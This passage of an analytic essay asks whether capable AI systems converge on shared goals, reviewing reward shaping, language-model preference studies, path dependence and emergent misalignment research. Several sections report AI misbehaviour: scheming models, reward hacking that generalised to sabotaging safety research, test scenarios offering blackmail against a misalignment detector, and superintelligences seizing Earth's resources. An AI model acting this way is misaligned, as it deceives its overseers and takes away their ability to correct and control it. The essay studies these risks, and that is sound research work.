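A patient paperclip machine would do better. It would make no paperclips until it had won, so it would grow exactly as fast as its rival, and competition would favor neither. Competition in this example would produce some correlation between goals and capability by eliminating goals that require using resources immediately, but a huge variety of long-term goals would remain, including making paperclips.

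The essay already answers this reply by arguing that a system's motives also have to survive reflection and new concepts. This would matter in a long race only if preserving the motives kept using up resources. If reinterpreting "paperclip" used up a thousandth of the machine's resources every year, the machine would fall to 37% of its rival's size after 1,000 years. If it used resources only once, for example to store a definition, it would stay only slightly behind. The essay doesn't estimate either amount. A machine that valued intelligence would also have to decide what counted as intelligence as its concepts changed, which looks at least as hard as deciding what counts as a paperclip.

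Valuing intelligence for its own sake could be a handicap. The sea squirt stops maintaining brain tissue that it no longer needs, but an agent that loved intelligence would keep it. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple programs could beat smarter ones by copying themselves quickly and stealing useful tricks. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a fair point about ants, but it changes the claim from which agents survive to which agents dominate.

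Competition might also end early. Bostrom calls an agent with no significant rivals a "singleton", and the essay's author accepts that a machine with a silly goal might need to win only once. The author replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. These tasks take intelligence, but a singleton could do them for the sake of paperclips. Its copies are a greater concern, because they might develop different goals and compete with one another.

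The author lists five observations that would count against the essay's view:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training goals through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options.
- Agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.
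- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A singleton locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

Such a list is helpful, but the second test would be hard to apply. A patient paperclip machine would also pursue more options, so an observer could easily mistake its behaviour for the drift the author predicts. The last observation would come too late to be useful, and the author says it would make the view "much less comforting", not necessarily false. Even a sympathetic commenter had some trouble making the prediction concrete enough to bet on.

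### Rewards that make learning easier

Taylor makes a more modest argument that does not depend on competition between superintelligences. It concerns Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and eventually fight a dragon. A designer who cares only about whether a system beats the game could reward it only for doing so, but Taylor says this fails in practice. A system also rewarded for exploring and finding resources is much more likely to win.

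Suppose that beating the game takes ten steps, and that a beginner acting at random has a one in ten chance of completing each step. If the only reward is at the end, the beginner will earn it about once in ten billion games. If every step has its own reward, the beginner will complete the first step about once in ten games, learn to do it reliably and move on to the next.

Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal architecture, because some goals a designer could reward lead to more capable systems than others. She allows that another architecture might treat all goals equally. Her claim is therefore compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but it predicts a correlation between intelligence and final goals among systems trained with reinforcement learning.

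Published experiments partly support her. Rewarding curiosity can make a system much more capable, but this depends on the environment. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave a game-playing system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few rewards, the system scored about 8,150 on average with the bonus and about 2,500 without it. But the bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and the system made no progress in Pitfall with or without it.

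A useful reward need not change what the best strategy is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every situation s a score Φ(s), such as the number of useful tools the player has. When the player moves from s to s′, add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the system discounts each further step into the future. If the game goes on indefinitely and the scores are bounded, the discounted bonuses add up to

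Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting score is left. The total bonus is therefore the same whatever the player does, so it can't make a worse strategy look better. The bonus can still help beginners see that they are making progress.

So designers can sometimes help a system learn without giving an ideal player any reason to value tools for their own sake. A cruder bonus for every new tool could change the best strategy, so that the system might collect tools forever instead of fighting the dragon. In both cases, the trained system's final goal may differ from what was rewarded, as in the coin game. Taylor's example is good evidence that some rewards produce more capable systems, but weaker evidence that capable systems will share final goals.

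### Values that evolution produced

Taylor suggests that evolution may have worked in a similar way. Humans have desires that usually helped their ancestors spread their genes, but don't seem to have a direct desire to spread them as widely as possible. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen similarly treats an animal's sense of taste as a substitute for natural selection. It makes the animal spit out a bitter berry, so caution can be favoured without the animal dying of poisoning. More intelligent animals have more elaborate substitutes, such as the ability to imagine pain before it happens.

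Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together because an agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then evaluated every possible plan would never finish. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, it would have to consider some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Animals instead notice dangers and opportunities and largely ignore everything else.

Any intelligent agent needs a way to ignore most possibilities, but it could use its goal to choose which ones to ignore. Chess programs give each position a rough score so that they don't have to search every sequence of moves. Programmers can use the same method for losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces. The goal changes which possibilities are relevant, but much of the method for selecting them stays the same.

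Heylighen and Land both start from natural selection but reach opposite conclusions about AI. Heylighen thinks AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because people select them for usefulness. He also rejects instrumental convergence, partly because no agent could list every obstacle to its plans, from hurricanes to nesting birds. But an agent can see that better internet access would help without listing every obstacle, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite having no evolutionary history of competing for food.

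Heylighen agrees with Land that selection for survival would not make machines kind. He writes that competition for resources promotes selfishness, so organisms treat others mainly as rivals. The April 2026 essay also denies that "love for humans" follows from its argument, and its author told a commenter that they were not presenting peaceful coexistence as likely. If every superintelligence valued intelligence above all else, we would know their final goal, but they would still have a reason to turn the Earth into computers. Bostrom points out that humans would be a physical resource for such a machine, and possibly a threat to it.

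## Whether language models' values converge as they become more capable

Most of the arguments so far concern agents that nobody has built. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already exist at many levels of ability, so researchers can ask them what they prefer and check whether more capable models answer differently. If capable models from different companies all preferred the same things, this would be some evidence of convergence. Armstrong thought convergence very unlikely among superintelligences.

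In an early study, *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many AI-safety benchmarks rose with their general capability. It is hard to infer models' values from these scores, because a capable model may just be better at working out which answer the testers want. Ren then joined a project that compared models' preferences directly.

### Choosing between 500 outcomes

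In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They report testing 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, although an appendix lists ten more open-source ones. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

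Models sometimes choose A whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose A counted as indifferent. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

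P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose less poverty has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference in means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose less poverty 84% of the time, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If both standard deviations were half as large, the figure would be Φ(2), or 98%.

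If one set of utilities correctly predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's preferences are consistent enough to be summarised as a ranking. A model with consistent preferences could still rank outcomes in any order.

### What changed in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. In the largest models, they found cycles less than 1% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes.

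Their evidence for convergence comes from comparing the utilities of different models. They treated each model's utilities as a long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of lists:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Proportional lists score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0. For example, utilities of (2, 0, −2) for three outcomes have a similarity of 1 with (1, 0, −1) and 0.5 with (0, 2, −2). Pairs of capable models had more similar utilities than pairs of weak ones. The researchers also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much their utilities for each outcome varied. This variation fell substantially as scores rose.

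Two other findings concern goals that Omohundro expected intelligent systems to share. The researchers labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which depends on physical force, from non-coercive power. Preference for coercive power fell as models became more capable, although it remained strong in a few capable models. Preference for non-coercive power was moderate and did not change with capability. This is mildly reassuring, and not what we would expect if intelligence by itself made AI systems want power.

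The other, less reassuring finding is that larger models objected more strongly to large reversals in their preferences, as Gandhi did to the pill. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently and asked it about a future in which its preference between them had reversed. They say the result doesn't show that present-day models resist changes to their values. A simpler explanation is that a model that strongly prefers curing a disease to spreading one may dislike a future in which an AI prefers spreading it, whether or not the model is that AI.

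Mazeika and colleagues suggest that similar data is driving the convergence. In pre-training, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of which is the same across companies. Larger models tend to form similar descriptions of the world from this text, so they might also form similar evaluations. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

### Closer values or clearer answers

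Similarity scores can rise even if no model's values change. Weak models may misread some descriptions or respond to irrelevant details in the wording, which would make their utilities look more different from one another than they are. Statisticians have a standard formula for this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real preferences rather than confusion. As an invented example, suppose the true correlation between any two models' preferences is 0.8, and the reliability is 0.4 for weak models and 0.95 for strong ones. The observed correlation will be 0.32 between two weak models and 0.76 between two strong ones. Values would therefore appear to converge as models became more capable, even though the true correlation was the same throughout.

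*Value Portrait* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It compared 44 models and found that most prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction. Within a family of models, the smaller ones gave similar scores to every value, while the larger ones had more distinct preferences. So larger models may differ from smaller ones partly in having definite preferences at all.

Many of the 500 outcomes are also easy to rank. Almost everyone would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth, so models that agree on this show little more than that they understand the outcomes. Convergence is more interesting where people disagree. When Mazeika and colleagues asked current models about 150 proposals for American policy, the models' preferences were tightly clustered and leaned to the left. Better comprehension can't easily explain this, because politicians who understand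 the same proposals still disagree about them.

### Making an outcome better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They kept 100 ladders after checking them with human reviewers and another AI model.

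They then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements about other things, asking each question 20 times. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. For example, a model that chose the seven rungs 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. Ajayi and colleagues call the share of passes "strict monotonicity".

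They tested ten models, several of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, which made 16 set-ups. The average score was 59.5% according to their main table and 58.1% according to one of their charts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
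| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Mini was more consistent than the larger standard model, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning increased consistency in all three GPT-5.4 models but reduced it in GLM-4.5.

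Ajayi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about the effect of model size. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one, so a small model may inherit preferences it would not have formed alone. The researchers also suggest that distillation itself might make preferences more consistent. If so, Mini's score would reflect how OpenAI made it as well as its size.

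The pass mark is also very strict, because a single downward step fails a ladder. If each of the six steps had only an 8% chance of going down, about 61% of ladders would pass, which is close to the average score. The models clearly detected the improvements, since they chose the better of two rungs from the same ladder about 97% of the time when asked to compare them.

A model can also pass by ignoring the ladder. If it always preferred the other statement, all seven of its figures would be zero, so they would never fall. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest score although its choices changed little from one rung to the next. With reasoning on, Opus showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of cases, compared with an average of 77%. Strict monotonicity therefore does not measure how well a model's preferences follow the quality of the outcomes.

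The two studies are compatible, because capable models can rank a fixed list with very few cycles and still make small mistakes when someone changes the items slightly. But the ladder results are a good reason to doubt that capable models have a precise utility function, and so to doubt that they are converging on the same one. Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency varied greatly by subject. When models answered without reasoning, the average score was 68% for questions about life and species but 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, although religion had only one ladder. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

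### Choosing tasks that models have to perform

Spending an afternoon in the garden is better evidence that you prefer gardening to television than saying so. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 20 models from ten companies. The models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions, or between two pieces of professional work, and then had to start on whatever they had chosen.

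The models agreed closely about which types of question they liked. The researchers ranked ten types by how much each model liked them, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. Models liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

For professional work, the typical correlation between two models' preferences was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one. Weak models tended to agree with one another, as did strong models. Weak and strong models therefore seem to prefer different things, which would mean that preferences correlate with capability without converging. If the weak models were only confused, they should disagree with one another too.

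However, the weak and strong models differed in other ways. All six of the strongest models could use a reasoning step, while none of the six weakest used one. The strong models were also generally newer, so their developers may have used different training methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that either capability or a different training process could be responsible.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing questions (correlation −0.67). But some weak models strongly favoured either the first or the second option, regardless of its content. When the researchers removed the models with the strongest bias, the correlation was −0.60 by the usual measure, while the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. For professional work, the correlation shrank to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

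Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because they consider a preference that depends on the order of the options inconsistent, whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues would treat the same behaviour as indifference. Both readings are reasonable, but the choice between them affects how much consistency appears to grow with capability.

One preference did become stronger in more capable models. They increasingly avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, compared with creative tasks of the same length. Among the nine models that always used a reasoning step, the correlation between capability and this aversion was 0.83. Developers presumably didn't intend the aversion, because customers want AI systems to do tedious work.

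The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When the researchers instead gave the models a computer and free time, the models' interests diverged. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues describe a similar contrast in work by Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated values agreed almost perfectly but that the models often behaved differently from what they had said. Models therefore seem to agree more in their writing than in their behavior.

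### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave stable answers when the questions were translated into other languages, contained typing errors or had different labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and compared the answers with those the models gave when asked directly.

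The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of settings. Both figures can be true because the outcomes fell into groups that were far apart. A model may always rank saving lives above receiving money, which keeps the overall correlation high, but differ between settings in which lives it ranks first.

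These finer judgements include some of the most alarming results from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues found that such exchange rates depended heavily on the setting. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

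Claude, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the small Llama 8B model was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if capable models were settling on one fixed set of values. A capable model may just be better at producing the kind of text each setting calls for. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) likewise reports that models express inconsistent values across uses.

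### Whether these preferences are final goals

A final goal should affect what an agent does when it has a chance to achieve the goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences in the usual way, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

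Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entries written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when the researchers told them how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When it was something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

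This is strong evidence that ranking a cause highly doesn't motivate a model to write better for it. It is weaker evidence that models have no goals, because a model may not believe the sponsor is real, or its training may have taught it to put the same effort into every legitimate task. Developers had probably trained models to avoid the harmful causes, which would explain why only those made a difference. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

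Mazeika and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking applies to more than one form of question, but naming a painting is still only a statement of preference, because the model did not have to give anything up to save it.

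A preference that guides action may still be instrumental, as a preference for $500,000 over $10 probably is. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued some situations according to how likely those situations were to lead to good outcomes, and that this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The utilities they fitted therefore mix final goals with instrumental ones, and models could share instrumental goals even if their final goals differed.

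The evidence supports calling these results measurements of models' preferences, if "preference" means a tendency to choose one thing over another in a particular setting. Calling them measurements of final goals would require evidence that a model will pursue the same outcome across many settings, including when that takes effort.

### Capability or common data

More capable models seem to give more similar answers, though those answers may be only loosely related to final goals. Capability could cause this directly, for instance if better reasoning led every model to the same evaluations. But the similarity could also come from how the most capable models are trained. They learn from overlapping text, and developers then use similar methods, with similar aims, to turn them into helpful assistants (called post-training).

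Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, which have been through both stages. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell which stage produced the preferences, because they had no models that had only been pre-trained. Ajayi and colleagues included one such model, GLM-4.5 Base. It passed the strict ladder test only 10.1% of the time, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in 87.4% of cases. Pre-training alone therefore seems to be enough to give a model a rough sense of which outcomes are better. This fits the hypothesis about common data, although a single model can't show that common data makes different models agree.

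Comparing models from the same family is more informative because they differ in size but are likely to have similar data and training. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared three sizes of model in each of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral 2 families. It found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its endorsement of limits on human rights, and attributed the models' biases to training data or alignment procedures. By contrast, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a research review, concluded that larger models generally align more closely with desirable human values. Both can be right, since the review covers many values and kinds of model, and larger models have often had more careful post-training.

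Models can also have very different preferences at the same level of ability. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as different American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning, could evaluate outcomes in very different ways, although playing a politician is not the same as having that politician's goals. The researchers also changed a smaller model's preferences with a modest amount of further training.

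Common data and similar post-training are therefore the more likely explanation for what capable models agree about. Capability probably explains more of how definite and consistent their answers are, since a model has to understand an outcome before it can have a settled view of it. Capability may also help a model absorb the values in its training text, in which case more capable models would match those values more closely, whatever they were.

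A better experiment would train models of several sizes on two collections of text that express very different values, and give them all the same post-training. If the largest models agreed whichever collection they were trained on, capability would be the better explanation for convergence. The training data would be the better explanation if the models formed two groups that moved further apart as size increased. None of these studies did this, and they all used models trained on much the same human writing. Their results may predict the stated preferences of the next chatbot fairly well, but they are little evidence about a capable system trained on something else.

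## How the development path sets an AI's goals

People decide which text a language model learns from, which answers it should imitate and which behavior to reward. If these decisions largely determine a model's goals, any correlation between intelligence and goals results from how the models were trained, and it could disappear or reverse if people trained them differently.

Suppose two groups of developers make 100 systems each, using different methods that we'll call path A and path B.

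| | Friendly weak systems | Friendly strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Path B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Within each path, intelligence has no connection with friendliness. Across all 200 systems, 82% of the weak ones are friendly but only 58% of the strong ones are, because most of the strong systems come from path B, where a smaller share of systems are friendly. An observer who ignores the paths may wrongly conclude that intelligence makes AI systems unfriendly. Learning a system's path removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about whether it is friendly. Learning its level of intelligence removes about 0.05 bits, or none if the path is already known.

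If path A's developers built another strong system, someone using the pooled figures would estimate a 58% chance that it was friendly, but the actual chance would be 90%. If path B's developers improved their methods until 95% of their systems were friendly, the pooled figures would become 91% for weak systems and 94% for strong ones. The correlation would reverse even though intelligence still had no effect on goals.

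### What developers want to build

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper describes several situations in which most capable AIs would have similar goals. Three of them depend on how people build AI:

- Easy alignment: giving an AI human-compatible motives turns out to be about as easy as giving it any others. The vast majority of developers want such motives, so most AIs have them.
- Emulated or evolved minds: developers copy brains or imitate evolution, and the results inherit motives like ours.
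- Bounded services: developers build systems that each do a limited job, and nobody builds a general optimiser.

Cooper thinks easy alignment may be the most important factor, because software engineers overwhelmingly want to avoid wiping out the world, and this could outweigh even a very hard theoretical problem. Cooper also thinks goals might converge strongly in the short term but much less in the long run. That could still be good enough if friendly systems had a head start.

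A reader replied that these situations don't rule out a system that learns a goal its developers never chose, or one that seeks resources to pursue whatever goal it has. This is a good objection, because developers' intentions only help if the developers know how to carry them out. Bounded services have also become less realistic since 2022. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its Mythos Preview model was more capable than any of its earlier models and that people were using it more autonomously.

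### Why the same training can give different results

Developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. Pre-training on human text teaches it to write like many kinds of people, which is why Llama 3.3 70B could answer as either Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, makes some ways of answering more likely than others. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. At each stage, several goals may fit the training equally well.

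Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes a network that is trained to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both work in training, but the network consistently learns to sort by colour. Hubinger is mainly worried about scheming. A schemer and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically during training, so which one the developers get depends on the kind of solution training tends to find.

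In his account, if path dependence is high, repeated training runs can produce very different models, because the result depends on what a model happens to learn along the way. If it is low, similar runs all end with essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data.

There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on exactly the same data, and some of the resulting models performed very differently on new tasks. But networks that are learning arithmetic can spend a long time on rules that don't work and then all arrive at the exact method, so their early mistakes don't affect the method they end up with. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and he thought there was a continuum between the two.

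Hubinger's distinction between high and low path dependence is narrower than the question of whether goals depend on the development path. Low path dependence would mean only that the accidental details of a training run don't matter much. Even if every run on the same data produced the same goal, developers could get a different one by changing the data.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes what high and low path dependence would mean in practice. If path dependence is high, a test halfway through training is good evidence about the finished model, and a small correction early on can have a lasting effect. But two companies that follow nearly the same method could end up with very different AIs. If path dependence is low, the two companies should get similar AIs, but early tests are less reliable because later learning may replace whatever they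 measured.

Hebbar and Hubinger also raise the possibility that general-purpose reasoning develops late in training and wipes out much of what a network learned earlier. If this happened in every run, goals would change at about the same level of ability each time, and an observer would find a correlation that seemed to come from intelligence itself. But the correlation might be peculiar to that training method, and people could check only by training capable systems in some other way.

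One reader of their post doubted there is a single answer and thought some training processes are probably much more path-dependent than others. If so, developers could to some extent choose how predictable their models will be.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training could make a model misbehave in ways largely unrelated to that training. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about subjects other than programming, the models then gave harmful answers, such as advising people to electrocute themselves.

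Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the effect didn't appear in models that had learned from secure code, or from insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

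*Follow the Gradient* also cites evidence that different kinds of narrow training push models towards the same general pattern of misalignment. On this account, training finds the general pattern more easily than a narrow habit of writing bad code, partly because the general pattern has more influence on the text used in pre-training. A person who secretly sabotages a client's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and a model trained on a lot of text about people may generalise accordingly. So the effect of fine-tuning may depend on associations learned in pre-training.

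The original study reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a new test of 240 unfinished sentences for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

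Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. They then trained 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, repeating everything once with different random settings. Another AI model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
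|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run but not clearly in the other, although the model and the data were the same. This looks like path dependence in Hubinger's sense, but two runs are too few to measure it, and some of the difference may be noise in the scores.

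Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training, and found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned. In one DeepSeek run, the last safe copy came after 8 of the 40 training steps. The copies from before and after the change were about equally good at the task but had very different attitudes. In two of the seven cases, avoiding misalignment meant stopping training when the model had learned only 75% or 87% of the task.

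Skill at writing insecure code is a poor measure of intelligence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also measured general capability. They fine-tuned each of eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and in six of the models general capability fell by no more than 1.7 points. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself.

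Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items and leaving out those too close to a model's training. Two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed. Earlier research they cite similarly found that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice made them recommend harmful things. A developer's choice of data can therefore affect which bad tendencies a model acquires as well as how strong they are.

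These experiments are good evidence that training can make models of nearly equal capability behave very differently. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because a model that writes about taking over the world when asked for its wishes may not try to do it.

### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning can have similar effects without any harmful examples. A model "reward hacks" when it earns its reward without doing the task, such as by making a program stop before the tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

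The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but it didn't become misaligned more generally. This method is called inoculation prompting. When cheating is allowed, it no longer implies that the model is dishonest.

Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment independently with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail, and the instructions included hints about how to cheat. Afterwards they put the model in invented situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AIs. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the company to give the model more influence.

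In five runs where the model learned to cheat, its average misalignment scores were between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. With inoculation prompting, the model also learned to cheat, but its scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. In some runs without inoculation, the model happened not to learn to cheat, and its misalignment didn't rise either. All of these runs started from the same model, so intelligence is very unlikely to explain the differences.

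Jose and Stastny then tried delivering the reassuring message earlier. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents which said that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without this training.

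The message therefore helped as an instruction during reinforcement learning but not as background reading beforehand. Part of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents had made it more willing to interfere with the monitoring system. But the documents still led to worse results when the researchers excluded the test of that behavior. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of removing it. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions that the model had no prior reason to associate with it, the model adopted those opinions after learning to cheat.

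This is the clearest example of training order affecting what a model becomes, although it comes from one model and a few runs. Inoculation may not always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in other models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies leave open whether reinforcement learning creates the tendency to cheat or only brings out an existing one.

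### How size changes what a model learns

If larger models became misaligned more easily, capability and values would be correlated even among models with identical training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, model size correlated at 0.67 with the effect of training on insecure code and at 0.90 with the effect of training on harmful medical data. Only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both coding runs.

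Other results are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were less misaligned, though the result could easily be due to chance. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found misalignment in about 42% of answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after medical training, and in at most 9% from an 8-billion-parameter one. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The correlation of 0.67 comes from 13 models made by four companies, so it may partly reflect how those companies train their largest models.

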